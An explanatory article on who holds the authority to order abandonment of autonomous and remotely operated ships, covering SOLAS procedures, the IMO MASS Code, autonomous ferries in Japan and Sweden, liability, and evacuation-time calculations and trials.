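# Who should decide to abandon an autonomous ship: human and algorithmic judgement in emergencies at sea

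## What is the decision to abandon ship, and which autonomous ships have people to evacuate?

Abandoning ship means moving everyone off a vessel and into lifeboats, liferafts or the care of rescuers, because the ship can no longer keep them alive or soon will not. It is the last step in a longer emergency routine. On a conventional ship, the master (captain) commands the vessel, has overriding authority and responsibility for its safety, and decides whether to abandon it. People may die from smoke or sinking if they stay too long, but leaving too early means risking death in a small boat on open water while the damaged ship is still afloat.

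Most of the rules behind the routine come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates international shipping. Its main safety treaty is the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). According to the IMO's summary, Chapter III covers life-saving equipment and how to ensure that people survive if they have to leave the ship. SOLAS applies to passenger ships on international voyages and, according to the trade website Marine Insight, to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume). Ferries that never leave their own country's waters follow national rules instead, including all the autonomous ferries described below.

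### From the first alarm to rescue

A smoke detector, a flooding sensor or a sailor who smells burning first alerts the bridge to an emergency. Somebody normally goes to look, because detectors give false alarms. If the report is confirmed, the master sounds the general emergency alarm, which is at least seven short blasts followed by one long blast on the whistle, repeated on electric bells. The signal means that people should gather, not that they should leave the ship.

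The gathering is called the muster, or assembly; the IMO treats the two words as synonyms in a circular on passenger briefings. Passengers go to their stations, put on lifejackets and wait while the crew count them. The crew follow the muster list, a posted table of who does what. Under guidance from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the list must set out the emergency signals, what crew and passengers should do when they hear the alarm, and how the order to abandon ship will be given. The SOLAS abandon ship drill also begins with summoning passengers and crew to muster stations, according to LearnMarine's *What else might you need to know about abandon ship drill?*

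While the count goes on, other crew members prepare the survival craft, which are the lifeboats and liferafts. OCIMF, the oil companies' marine safety forum, defines survival craft as craft able to sustain people in distress from the time they abandon the ship. The crew take off covers, check engines and bring the boats to the deck where people will board.

Once people have reached the muster stations, the master or a substitute, such as the chief officer, gives the order to abandon ship by voice, according to Marine Insight's *Different Types of Alarms on Ships*. The whistle signal that goes with the order sounds like the general alarm, so people need the spoken order to know that they should leave the ship rather than gather. Anyone who wants to run a ship without crew has to decide who or what will give that order.

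People board the boats, and the crew lower them, release the hooks and motor clear. *Survival craft embarkation and launching arrangements* (1996), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires that all the survival craft needed for everyone aboard can be launched, fully loaded, within 30 minutes of the abandon-ship signal. The rule sets no limit on how long the master takes to decide before the signal sounds.

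Rescue is the last stage and may be hours away. The Danish Maritime Authority (2003) defines a rescue boat as one that picks up people in distress and marshals the survival craft, which in practice means keeping them together. Other ships or helicopters then recover the survivors.

The crew can undo nearly everything they do before the spoken order to abandon ship. The US rules on *Emergency signals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, include one signal that sends people to boat stations and another that dismisses them. Crews can also muster large numbers of people without abandoning ship. Galea (2012) describes five semi-unannounced assembly trials, held to collect data for evacuation models, in which the crews of three passenger ships at sea safely assembled 5,600 passengers. The trials involved no smoke or list, and a muster in a real fire can go wrong if the fire reaches the assembly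 station. But mustering people as a precaution has few drawbacks. Preparing the boats is mostly reversible as well, though a crew cannot repack a liferaft after inflating it.

Launching the lifeboats is different because it is dangerous and hard to reverse. Many lifeboat deaths have happened during the launch, often because of faulty hooks, according to Cruise & Ferry Review (2024). The danger is serious enough that in 2009 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed that crews need not, as a general rule, be in the boats when launching them for drills. In a real abandonment the boats go down full, perhaps at night, with passengers who have never been in one. A crew can hoist a rescue boat back aboard with a few people in it, but getting several hundred people out of lifeboats in a swell and back onto a burning ship is not realistic. So a master who is unsure can sound the alarm, muster everyone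 and ready the boats, and hold back only the order to abandon ship.

### Why one person aboard gives the order

The oldest reason is that nobody else could make the decision. Before radio, people ashore did not know that a ship was in trouble until it failed to arrive. Radio removed that reason, but the practice continued, and other arguments support it.

One reason to leave the decision to the master is that the whole muster list depends on a single order. If two people gave different orders, half the crew might be lowering boats while the rest sent passengers back inside. The master is also well informed, because reports from the engine room, the fire party and the boat deck all come to the bridge, where the master can feel the ship's movement and see the water the boats would be lowered into. The master shares the danger too, which is a strong incentive to decide well, although fear and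 attachment to the ship can also distort judgement. Under the IMO's circular, companies tell passengers in advance what to expect if the master orders an evacuation.

These arguments depend to different degrees on the decision-maker being aboard. A person ashore could give a single clear order, provided the communication link holds. The other two arguments are weaker for someone ashore, who has only the information that sensors and people aboard send, and who is safe whatever happens to the ship.

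### Autonomous, remotely operated and crewless

People use these three words as if they meant the same thing, and for an evacuation the differences are what count.

"Autonomous" refers to what makes a ship's decisions, "remotely operated" to where its operators are, and "crewless" to who is aboard. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for cargo ships in effect since 1 July 2026, equipment is autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", a definition that covers a wide range of ships. On a remotely operated ship, remote operators run some or all of the functions from a remote operations centre (ROC), usually ashore. A crewless ship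 has no crew aboard but may carry passengers, technicians or survivors from another ship.

Any of the three can occur without the others. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Does not fear for his job after first automatic fjord crossing* describes an autonomous crossing by a crewed ship, the ferry Bastø VI, which left the quay, crossed a fjord and docked under its own steering with passengers aboard while the captain and mate supervised. A barge that someone ashore steers by joystick could be crewless but have hardly any autonomy. In practice, automation tends to relocate people more than it removes them. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe it as a shift of crew from ship to shore, where human operators still monitor the ships and sometimes control them.

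In 2018 the IMO began a review of how its rules would apply to such ships, and IMO (2018) announced preliminary "degrees of autonomy" for the purpose. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, summarises the four degrees as follows:

- Degree one: seafarers aboard run the ship, with automated decision support.
- Degree two: people elsewhere operate the ship, and seafarers remain available aboard.
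- Degree three: people elsewhere operate the ship, and it has no crew aboard.
- Degree four: the ship's own systems determine its actions without human direction.

This scale is a poor guide to evacuation because it refers to seafarers only in the first three degrees and never refers to passengers. A degree-four ship could be empty or have 500 people on board. The adopted text of the MASS Code is organised around "modes of operation", meaning autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board, although Morgan presents the Code as covering the four degrees. The modes are an improvement because they treat human presence as a separate matter.

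### Who is aboard when the alarm sounds

With nobody aboard there is no evacuation, but the operators may still have to give up the ship, which means they stop fighting the fire, leave the hull to salvors or let it sink. This decision concerns property, pollution and the safety of other ships, and delay does not trap anyone inside. Without a crew, anchor windlasses would have to work automatically or by remote control, and a tow would have to be possible with nobody to handle the lines, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) points out. But an empty ship permits harsher measures. Carbon dioxide puts out an engine-room fire by displacing oxygen, which would also suffocate anyone there, so a crew must account for everyone before releasing it. An operator who is certain that the ship is empty can release it at once.

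That freedom ends when even one visitor comes aboard. Technicians board crewless ships to repair them, and pilots (local navigators who guide ships in and out of port) may board as well. The MASS Code groups both with persons in distress as "third parties", people who deal with the ship without operating it. Under its fire provisions, extinguishing systems should warn anyone aboard before and during release, and it should be possible to isolate the systems before anyone enters the space. A technician who knows one machine thoroughly may still not know where the liferaft is.

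A reduced crew has the right training but too few people. On a conventional ship, one team fights a fire while others count people and prepare the lifeboats. Three or four seafarers have to do these jobs one after another or leave some undone, so their ship may need to start its muster earlier than a fully crewed one.

Passenger ships raise the hardest cases. A single safety attendant has to calm people, find the missing ones, hand out lifejackets and operate the survival craft, possibly while talking to people ashore. If passengers travel alone, nobody aboard has a duty to do these things. Petermann, Alsos and colleagues (2026), who studied passengers on autonomous ferries, highlight the crew's traditional role in keeping passengers informed and offer guidelines for designing a service that people can trust. Screens and loudspeakers can probably take over much of that role on a normal crossing,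 but it is less clear whether they can get a frightened passenger to step into a liferaft.

The last group, people rescued during the voyage, is easy to forget. Ships have a duty to help people in distress at sea, and under the MASS Code rescue equipment should be safe to use whether or not there is a crew. People retrieved from the water should have safe accommodation and a way to talk to the ROC until they reach a place of safety. A cargo ship that left port with no one aboard can therefore have people to evacuate later in the voyage. They will not know the ship, some may be injured, and they may have just abandoned another ship.

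### Ships in service and on trial

Ships without any crew are still rare. The IMO's announcement of the MASS Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though successful trials are increasing. The best-known recent autonomous ships have people aboard.

Olympia Dream Seto is a Japanese ferry about 66 metres long, with room for 500 passengers. It runs between the city of Okayama and the island of Shodoshima across the Seto Inland Sea, which is crowded with ships, islands and reefs. The Japanese government certified it as the country's first MASS on 5 December 2025. Its first commercial service with autonomous navigation was on 11 December, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). The foundation, which runs the programme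 behind the ship, calls the technology "equivalent to Level 4". That level comes from a scale for self-driving cars and is different from the IMO's degree four.

Experienced crew stay aboard the ferry and can override the system by hand in an emergency, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*, so the trade publication Shippax was wrong to call these first runs "unmanned" in *World's first fully autonomous passenger ferry launches commercial service in Japan*. The operator, Kokusai Ryobi Ferry, told reporters that it would make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew knew the system better, the Sarawak Tribune reported. Baird Maritime's *Japanese ferry gets government approval to start commercial operations* likewise described a period of familiarisation voyages, with autonomous service due by the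 end of March 2026. For an evacuation, this is an ordinary ferry, with command on the bridge and crew to run the muster.

The same programme includes three cargo ships, which the Nippon Foundation planned to bring into autonomous service by March 2026. Genbu is a 135-metre container ship designed around full autonomy for the route between Kobe and Yokohama. Mikage is an existing container ship, and Hokuren Maru No.2 carries farm produce on a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres through fog and fishing fleets. Two centres ashore, one of which can be towed away from a natural disaster, support the ships by monitoring engines and planning routes. Even for Genbu, the stated aim is to reduce the crew's workload as far as possible. The foundation presents the shore centres as support, which suggests that a master aboard commands each of these ships as well.

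The small Stockholm ferry MF Estelle is closer to the difficult cases. Its owner Torghatten and the technology company Zeabuz designed the service to carry 24 passengers between two of the city's islands for 15 hours a day, with an operator aboard "at first", according to Marine Industry News' *World's first self-driving ferry launches*. Travel Tomorrow described a crew of one, a captain who guides the passengers while a control room on land monitors the trip. The captain is both master and safety attendant. In the long term the companies want to run everything from the control room. If they remove the captain to do so, up to 24 passengers will be on the water with nobody aboard who has the authority to order them off.

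## Who has the authority to order abandonment under present rules?

On a conventional ship, the master has the authority to order abandonment, and two international rules protect that authority from interference. Under SOLAS, the owner, charterer and operating company may not prevent the master from taking a decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires the company's safety management system, the written procedures that the crew follow, to give the master overriding authority over safety decisions. A manager ashore can therefore advise the master to wait for a tug, but cannot forbid the master to launch the lifeboats.

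"Overriding" means the master's judgement prevails when it conflicts with company procedures or commercial instructions. The rules set no method for making that judgement, and they grant the master no immunity if it turns out to be bad.

The master is subject to the authority of the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships, and to ensure that each is in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications. The negotiators had conventional ships in mind, but the law-of-the-sea scholar Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the article does not make the bridge the legal source of command. On this reading, the flag state's arrangement must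 produce qualified and effective control, which a master ashore could exercise. Software probably could not serve as master, because the article refers to a master and officers who hold qualifications.

### The human master in the MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. Its provisions use "should" rather than "shall", and flag states can choose whether to apply them. The Code supplements SOLAS and the other treaties, and applies only where the flag state's maritime authority considers those treaties impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. It therefore creates no new power to order people off a ship. It sets out conditions under which the master's existing power should continue when machines or people ashore do part of the crew's work.

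Under paragraph II/8.7.3, every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary. The master is responsible for safe operation at all times and may be aboard or at a remote operations centre. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reported that the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a classification society (a company that sets and checks technical standards for ships), also noted that the master may be off the ship but must be able to intervene.

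Both accounts are accurate, but they omit the restriction that matters most for an evacuation. Under paragraph II/14.2.1.12 of the IMO text, if there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be physically on board too, "to ensure the safety of personnel and operations". Where a company plans to have people aboard, the Code therefore keeps the traditional arrangement, in which the person who can order abandonment is on the ship with those who would have to leave it. A master ashore would normally decide only whether to abandon a ship with no one on board.

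Only one master should be responsible for a ship at any given time, although several may hold the post in turn during a voyage. Each handover to or within a centre ashore should give the new master enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship. The IMO text sets no maximum number of ships for one master. A centre that operates several ships needs a staffing document for each ship and an overall plan, all approved by the flag states concerned. Those states would have to identify any arrangement that could leave one master responsible for two ships on fire at the same time.

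Paragraph II/13.4.3 deals with the emergency itself. When an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated human operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. The wording guarantees an ability and does not oblige anyone to use it. Software could go on steering the ship during a fire as long as people can step in. (Whether a person ashore can do so in time is a separate question.)

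The IMO defines an "agent" as a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises control actions, which include decision-making. Within these definitions, a company could propose a system that sounds the general alarm by itself under stated conditions, or even one that orders people off the ship. But under other provisions, the people responsible for the ship should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate and override it. The company's safety management system should also maintain the master's overriding authority. At most, then, software could issue an order that a human master can cancel.

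The rules are less clear about who acts when the master cannot. On a conventional ship, the chief officer can give the order if the master is injured or missing. For autonomous ships, the committee agreed that it did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties "at this stage", according to the IMO's report on the May session. Companies should establish clear lines of authority between the crew and the remote operators, so a careful company will name a deputy. But the Code does not settle whether a master ashore may delegate the abandonment order to a remote operator, or to software by approving in advance a rule that triggers it. The handover provisions are little help during a fire because they call for ample time to hand over.

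### One reference to abandonment

The IMO Code refers to abandonment once, in a provision on equipment. Under paragraph III/18.2.4, the systems that connect a control station ashore with the ship should enable remote operators to take all the decisions needed for safe remote operation, "including support for abandonment of the MASS".

That phrase could mean that remote operators should be able to help with an abandonment someone else has ordered, for example by stopping the ship, alerting rescuers and passing on information about the fire, or it could authorise them to order people into the boats themselves. The first reading fits the rest of the Code better. If people are aboard, the master should be too, and letting someone ashore also give orders would undermine the rule of one responsible master. The provision also describes what a console must make possible, which would be an odd place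 to grant command. However, the sentence leaves the relation between "decisions" and "support" unclear, and a company that wanted remote operators to give the order could cite it.

The provisions on emergency planning are more general. An autonomous ship is approved to operate within a range of conditions called its operational envelope. If it leaves that range, it should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition that avoids harm while normal operation is restored. If no fallback state can handle the situation, the company's contingency plans apply. Abandonment belongs at this last stage, because stopping or anchoring the ship safely does not move people away from smoke.

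Paragraph II/11.2.4 of the IMO text lists what companies should consider when they write contingency plans, including the limits of the ship's emergency response, a minimum level of connection with the centre ashore, procedures for contacting shore-based assistance, cyber risks during an emergency and standby equipment. Staff should follow the predefined plans and adjust them as needed, and everyone involved in the response should have access to the relevant data wherever they are. All of this would help in an evacuation, but the list does not mention counting or mustering people, launching survival craft or deciding when to abandon ship.

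Part III, which contains the technical chapters, has the same gap. Its nine chapters cover navigation, connectivity, remote operations, stability, fire, search and rescue, cargo, anchoring and towing, and machinery, but none corresponds to SOLAS Chapter III on life-saving appliances.

SOLAS still applies, so an autonomous cargo ship needs lifeboats like any other. However, existing instruments presuppose a minimum number of people aboard to carry out the tasks, as the preamble to the IMO text acknowledges. The Code's fire and stability chapters help make up for the missing crew. For example, the fire chapter says that sensors should detect and locate a fire and that a separate means should confirm it. Under the stability chapter, software should help people assess whether a damaged ship will survive. For life-saving equipment, though, each flag state has to work out alone which SOLAS requirements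 still make sense, and record any exemption or equivalent arrangement.

The annexes do not mention evacuation, but they indicate which documents should show who can order it on a particular ship. Annex 1 of the IMO text calls for an "emergency response philosophy" among the design documents. It also calls for a task allocation summary, which sets out how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The flag state should be able to use this summary to judge the operators' workload and what help they would have in thinking the situation through. The record attached to the ship's safety certificate has a table for contingency plans, with columns for the conditions that activate each plan and the predefined actions.

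A company could write down who orders abandonment, on what evidence, and who or what would substitute for them, and the flag state could refuse approval until the company did so. The annexes do not require either to be that specific, and two flag states could approve different arrangements for identical ships.

### People rescued by a crewless ship

Suppose a crewless container ship, with its master in a control room ashore, finds a liferaft with 12 people in it. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires flag states to make their masters assist people in danger at sea, and Leite Neves da Luz points out that a remote master must therefore be able to make the ship carry out a rescue. The MASS Code calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship. Once the 12 are aboard, however, the ship is carrying people without a master physically present, which is contrary to the rule on the master's location.

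Under a literal reading of the rule, the ship fails to comply with the Code from the moment the first survivor climbs aboard until a master arrives by boat or helicopter. The rule might instead cover only the people a company expects to carry, because it appears among the principles for deciding how many crew a ship needs. This looser reading is more sensible, since under the literal one a ship would breach the Code by carrying out a rescue that the law obliges it to attempt. But the rule contains no exception for rescued people, although the IMO text refers to them elsewhere.

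The loose reading works less well for pilots and technicians. Their visits are planned, and a pilot who boards a crewless ship outside a port is plainly a person on board. A company could send a master out on the same boat, but that would reduce the savings from having no crew.

If the container ship then catches fire, only the master ashore has the authority to order the survivors off, because the master remains responsible in every mode of operation. The survivors may include the master of the ship they have just lost, who has the training and can smell the smoke but has no command of the container ship. The master ashore can give the order over the survivors' link to the control room, but nobody aboard has a duty to carry it out.

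People rescued by an uncrewed ship may also have no lifeboat to leave in, because a flag state might reasonably exempt a ship designed to sail without people from carrying lifeboats. Under the search and rescue chapter of the IMO text, rescued people should have access to "any arrangements provided for their safety". This sets no minimum, so a ship could satisfy the wording with a heated cabin and a radio.

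Flag states can address much of this before the IMO amends the Code. The company should already describe how and when a ship changes its mode of operation. A flag state could require this description to cover the arrival of survivors. The description would then need to state who commands, what survival craft the survivors can use without training, and how soon another ship should take them off.

### Passenger vessels and national approval

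Morgan reports that the IMO has deferred extending the Code to passenger vessels and will examine the question as experience accumulates. He considers the safety and liability issues much more complex for passengers than for cargo. The Code, the only international text written for autonomous ships, therefore does not cover the vessels with the most people to evacuate.

Passenger ships on international voyages remain fully subject to SOLAS. DNV reports that the same committee session approved revised notes on "safe return to port" and orderly evacuation. Those rules apply to passenger ships that are at least 120 metres long or have three or more main vertical zones (large sections separated by fire-resistant walls). After a fire or flooding, such a ship should be able to reach port using its own machinery while keeping everyone in a safe area. The rules make abandonment less likely, but they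 do not address who is in command.

A national authority decides whether an autonomous domestic ferry may carry passengers and who must be aboard. It can borrow a method from the IMO's guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, which let a designer show that an unusual arrangement is as safe as the one it replaces. The IMO text bases its own approval process on these guidelines. The method starts with a description of the intended operation and a risk assessment, followed by tests and final approval. A ferry's designer could follow the same steps and include evacuation in the risk assessment.

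The ferries in Japan and Sweden differ mainly in how much crew they have kept. Japan certified the software that steers Olympia Dream Seto without changing who commands the ship, and the ferry kept its crew. Sweden's MF Estelle carries only a captain, with no other crew to help muster passengers, though it is a much smaller vessel on a short crossing. On both ferries a master aboard can order the passengers off, so neither is a precedent for giving that authority to someone ashore.

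Estelle's operators in Sweden plan eventually to run everything from the control room. If the authorities borrowed the MASS Code's rule on the master's location, they would have to refuse, since the ferry's 24 passengers are persons on board. If they allowed it, they would accept for members of the public an arrangement that the Code does not recommend even for one trained seafarer on a cargo ship. That could still be defensible on a sheltered city crossing where a rescue boat is minutes away, but the justification would depend on the particular route and would not apply to a ferry on open water.

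### Responsibility is not the same as liability

The Code states that the master is responsible at all times, but it does not settle who is criminally liable or who must pay compensation. Leite Neves da Luz separates the master's operational responsibility from the accountability of those who design, deploy or operate software, and both from legal liability. Operational responsibility is the duty to run the ship safely and take the decisions. Criminal liability concerns whether the state may punish someone, and depends largely on national law and that person's own conduct. Civil liability concerns compensation, which a company may owe even if no individual did anything wrong.

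When the order to abandon comes too late, an investigator will want to know what the master knew, when, and what a competent master would have done with the same information. If the master was ashore, the investigator will also want to know, for example, whether the smoke alarm reached the control room and whether the video link was working. Leite Neves da Luz calls this danger a "capability gap", in which a person has a responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. A master in that position may be operationally responsible for a late order yet have a good defence to a criminal charge. Blame could then shift towards the company that designed the arrangement or the managers who understaffed it.

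Records will matter a great deal, and under the IMO text, systems should log enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, keep the data for at least 30 days and make them available to investigators on request. That minimum is short if a near miss comes to light slowly. The logs may also be less complete on the human side, because they can show that an alarm appeared on a screen but not whether the master understood it.

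An early order to abandon ship can look like a mistake in hindsight if someone dies when a lifeboat falls and the ship later reaches port under tow. SOLAS protects the master's judgement, so the company cannot block the order, but it does not decide who compensates the family. A fair assessment would have to rely on what the master could know at the time, including forecasts that turned out to be wrong. If courts judged the order by its outcome, masters would have a reason to delay abandoning ship.

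Software complicates both cases. If a system orders abandonment because of a faulty sensor, and people are hurt before the master can cancel the order, the master still has operational responsibility under the Code. But it would be hard to find personal fault in a master who approved nothing, received no warning and had ten seconds to react. The injured would more naturally claim against the shipowner, who might then try to recover the money from the software's developer. The developer might answer that the owner used the system outside its approved limits. Under the software chapter of the IMO text, software should be auditable and traceable to the entities that developed, deployed or operated it. This helps identify the parties to such a dispute but doesn't settle which of them should be liable.

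Strict liability, under which a party pays without proof of fault, would solve part of this problem because injured people would not need to prove whether a sensor, a programmer or a master caused the bad order. It would not help a prosecutor, who generally needs a person at fault. The IMO's report on the May session records one view that the work on autonomous ships should address liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy.

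*IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists three matters that the IMO's earlier review of its treaties left unresolved: the legal role of the master, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for decisions by autonomous systems. The Code largely settles the master's role and partly addresses the responsibilities of remote operators. It does not settle liability, although the IMO's Legal Committee has a separate work programme on autonomous ships.

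The Code may still affect court cases indirectly. Leite Neves da Luz expects that how flag states apply it will shape what authorities and the industry regard as reasonable. A company whose control room fell well short of the Code might then find it harder to argue that it had taken proper care, even though the Code was voluntary.

### The timetable to a mandatory code

When the Maritime Safety Committee next meets, in December 2026, it is due to re-establish its working group on autonomous ships and develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which states and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), work should follow in 2028 on a mandatory version and a possible new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force. The IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July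 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. DNV describes the 2032 date as the earliest possible and reports that the committee recognised it might have to revisit the timeline.

DNV also notes that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. This matters for abandonment because real cases are rare, and a few years of voyages by a small number of ships may produce none. Regulators would learn little from accident-free voyages about who should give the order or whether people would receive it. Leite Neves da Luz proposes deliberately testing difficult situations, including poor connections, transfers of command, overrides under time pressure and rescues by ships without crew. The rescue exercises could also simulate a fire on the rescue ship while the survivors are aboard and the master is ashore.

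## When is leaving safer than staying?

The decision to abandon ship, whether made on the bridge, ashore or by software, requires weighing the danger of leaving against the danger of staying. Simple arithmetic shows how the two compare, using illustrative probabilities and death rates that do not describe any real ship.

### The threshold

Let p be the chance of losing the ship before help comes, b the risk of death for someone still aboard when that happens, and a the risk of death in an orderly evacuation now. Someone who stays to the end dies with probability p × b, and someone who leaves dies with probability a. Leaving is therefore safer when

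p × b > a

or, put another way, when p is greater than a ÷ b. If a is 1% and b is 50%, the threshold is 2%. A master could then be right to abandon a ship that has a 97% chance of surviving. Most ships abandoned near the threshold would still be afloat the next day, so finding one adrift and empty does not show that the order was wrong.

The formula uses the same evacuation risk for everyone aboard, although a passenger who cannot climb into a lifeboat might face a risk of 5%, which raises that person's threshold to 10%. It includes deaths but not injuries. It also sets the risk of staying on a ship that survives at zero, although smoke can kill people on a ship that never sinks. Finally, it uses fixed values for a and b, although a growing list (a lean to one side) can make the boats harder to launch every minute.

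The formula's biggest omission is the master's option to wait a while and then decide. It covers only leaving now or staying to the end.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose 1,000 people are aboard a flooding ship. If everyone leaves now, each person has a 1% risk of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 10. In 15 minutes the crew will know whether they have contained the flooding, and there is an 80% chance that they will have. In that case everyone stays and nobody dies. Otherwise everyone leaves late, from a ship in worse condition.

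If the late evacuation kills 5% of the people aboard, waiting carries a 20% chance of 50 deaths, or 10 expected deaths, the same as leaving now. Waiting is better only if the late evacuation kills fewer than 5%. If it would kill 2%, for instance, waiting leads to four expected deaths instead of 10.

The basic formula leaves out the option of a short wait. If flooding that the crew cannot contain always sinks the ship, then p is 20% and staying to the end would result in 100 expected deaths. Leaving at once looks clearly better than that, but a short wait might be safer than either.

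More generally, for waiting to be safer, the death rate in the late evacuation has to be below a divided by the chance that the crew fails to contain the flooding. If the chance of containing it is 50%, the limit falls from 5% to 2%. If the chance is 95%, the limit rises to 20%.

Even a small rate of false reassurance can remove much of the benefit of waiting. Suppose that in one case out of 100 the flooding looks contained but is not, and the ship then sinks without warning and half the people aboard die. Waiting then adds five expected deaths, so it is safer only if the late evacuation kills fewer than 2.5%, rather than 5%.

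Waiting is worthwhile only if the master may learn something that changes the decision, or if conditions for leaving may improve, for example because a rescue ship is close. Otherwise, another fifteen minutes only brings the ship nearer to sinking. Repeating the calculation can also mislead the master, because each further wait can seem to add little risk by itself. The death rate in a late evacuation may rise slowly at first and then jump once there is no longer enough time to get everyone off.

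### Time available and time required

The time available is how long the ship, or a space in it, can keep people alive. The time required is how long it takes to alert, muster, embark and launch everyone. *Process, methods and tools for ship damage stability* (Vassalos, 2022) describes a way to calculate flooding risk from both. Engineers estimate how long a damaged ship takes to capsize and simulate how long people need to abandon it in dangerous scenarios. SOLAS has treated damage stability and evacuation time separately, according to *Sailing safe*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

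Survival craft can become unusable well before the ship sinks. SOLAS requires them to be deployable at a heel of 20 degrees (Cruise Industry News, *Study Confirms Seahaven System as a Key Advancement in Cruise Ship Safety*, 2025), so a crew cannot count on launching them beyond that angle.

For the time required, the main international standard is IMO's *Revised Guidelines on Evacuation Analysis for New and Existing Passenger Ships* (2016). SOLAS makes the analysis mandatory for new ro-ro passenger ships, the ferries that vehicles drive onto, and for other passenger ships built since 2020 that carry more than 36 passengers. The calculated evacuation time must satisfy

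1.25 (R + T) + ⅔ (E + L) ≤ n

where all times are in minutes. R is the response time, from the alarm until people start moving towards their assembly stations. T is the time they take to get there. E + L is the time for embarking and launching, which may not exceed 30 minutes. The limit n is 60 minutes for ro-ro passenger ships and for other passenger ships with up to three main vertical zones, and 80 minutes for larger ones. If embarking and launching take the full 30 minutes, they contribute 20 to the total. That leaves 32 minutes for response and travel under the 60-minute limit, or 48 minutes under the 80-minute limit.

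The calculation uses a factor of two-thirds because it assumes that embarkation overlaps with the end of the muster. A master who waits for a complete count before deciding loses that overlap, which can add up to 10 minutes. The calculation also starts at the alarm, so it leaves out any time the crew spend investigating a smoke detector first. Nor does it include any time the master spends deciding after the muster. A ship can therefore meet the 60-minute limit in the calculation and still need much longer from the first sign of trouble to the launch of the last boat.

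The limits come from an analysis of fire risk, according to the IMO guidelines. They do not predict how long a flooding ship will stay upright.

The calculation also makes other generous assumptions. It assumes that escape routes are fully available unless a scenario closes one, and that crew members are at their posts immediately. It also assumes that smoke, heat and toxic gases do not affect anyone, that families do not look for each other, and that the ship does not move or lean. Almost all the data come from buildings on land. The IMO guidelines acknowledge these limits and describe the aim as testing a design against benchmark scenarios rather than simulating a real emergency. The assumption about crew may not hold on an autonomous ferry, where the only crew member could be dealing with the fire when the calculation assumes that person is guiding passengers.

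### How long people take in practice

The EU research project SAFEGUARD ran the five assembly trials at sea in which crews mustered 5,600 passengers. *A Validation Data-Set and Suggested Validation Protocol for Ship Evacuation Models* (Galea, Deere and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from a cruise ship with 2,292 passengers. The passengers knew there would be a drill at some point during that part of the voyage, and the alarm sounded towards the end of breakfast. Infrared tags recorded when people reached their stations. The last tagged passenger in the data arrived after 27 minutes and 17 seconds, and the captain ended the exercise after 29 minutes.

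The fitted curve for response times centres on about two and a half minutes, but the slowest passenger on video took almost 23 minutes to start moving. Galea and colleagues excluded from the data a few people who turned up after the captain had declared the exercise over. That is reasonable for testing a computer model, but a master has to account for everyone.

If we take 29 minutes as R + T, the formula gives about 56 minutes for this ship, well within its 80-minute limit. But conditions were calm, it was morning, and the passengers were awake and expecting a drill.

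The simplified version of the IMO method assumes that people take 10 minutes to respond at night, against 5 by day. In more detailed simulations, modellers add 400 seconds for people who are asleep. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on SAFEGUARD calls this figure arbitrary because nobody had measured how long sleeping passengers take to respond. Neither the 10 minutes nor the 400 seconds accounts for a blackout, in which people have to feel their way along a corridor.

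The SAFEGUARD researchers simulated the effects of list and fire, which they could not safely test with passengers aboard. According to CORDIS, a heel of 20 degrees lengthened the average daytime muster on a cruise ship by 23%. Tilting the same ship lengthwise added 10%. On a ferry the increases were 10% and 6%. These are probably underestimates, because the model only reduced walking speed. On a real ship people would also hold handrails and move in single file, and some passengers with disabilities might be unable to move in certain directions.

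In a simulation of a large cruise ship, a severe fire lengthened the muster by 34% by day and 30% at night. Smoke slowed people down, but this hardly affected the total time, even at a walking speed of 0.3 metres per second. The muster took longer because people could not use any of the stairs in the burning zone and had to cross to those in the next zone. The model did not calculate deaths or injuries, so its results do not show that smoke is harmless.

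The factor of 1.25 in the formula is supposed to cover fire and the other simplifications together. In these simulations, the delay from fire alone exceeded that margin, and a 20-degree list by day used nearly all of it. Even with a fire, the ship easily met the official limit, with musters of about 20 minutes by day and 34 at night. Those figures imply a daytime muster of about 15 minutes without a fire, roughly half as long as passengers took in the trial on a ship of similar size. The comparison is rough, because the trial passengers could use only three main staircases, but it is a good reason not to assume that a real muster would be as fast as a simulated one.

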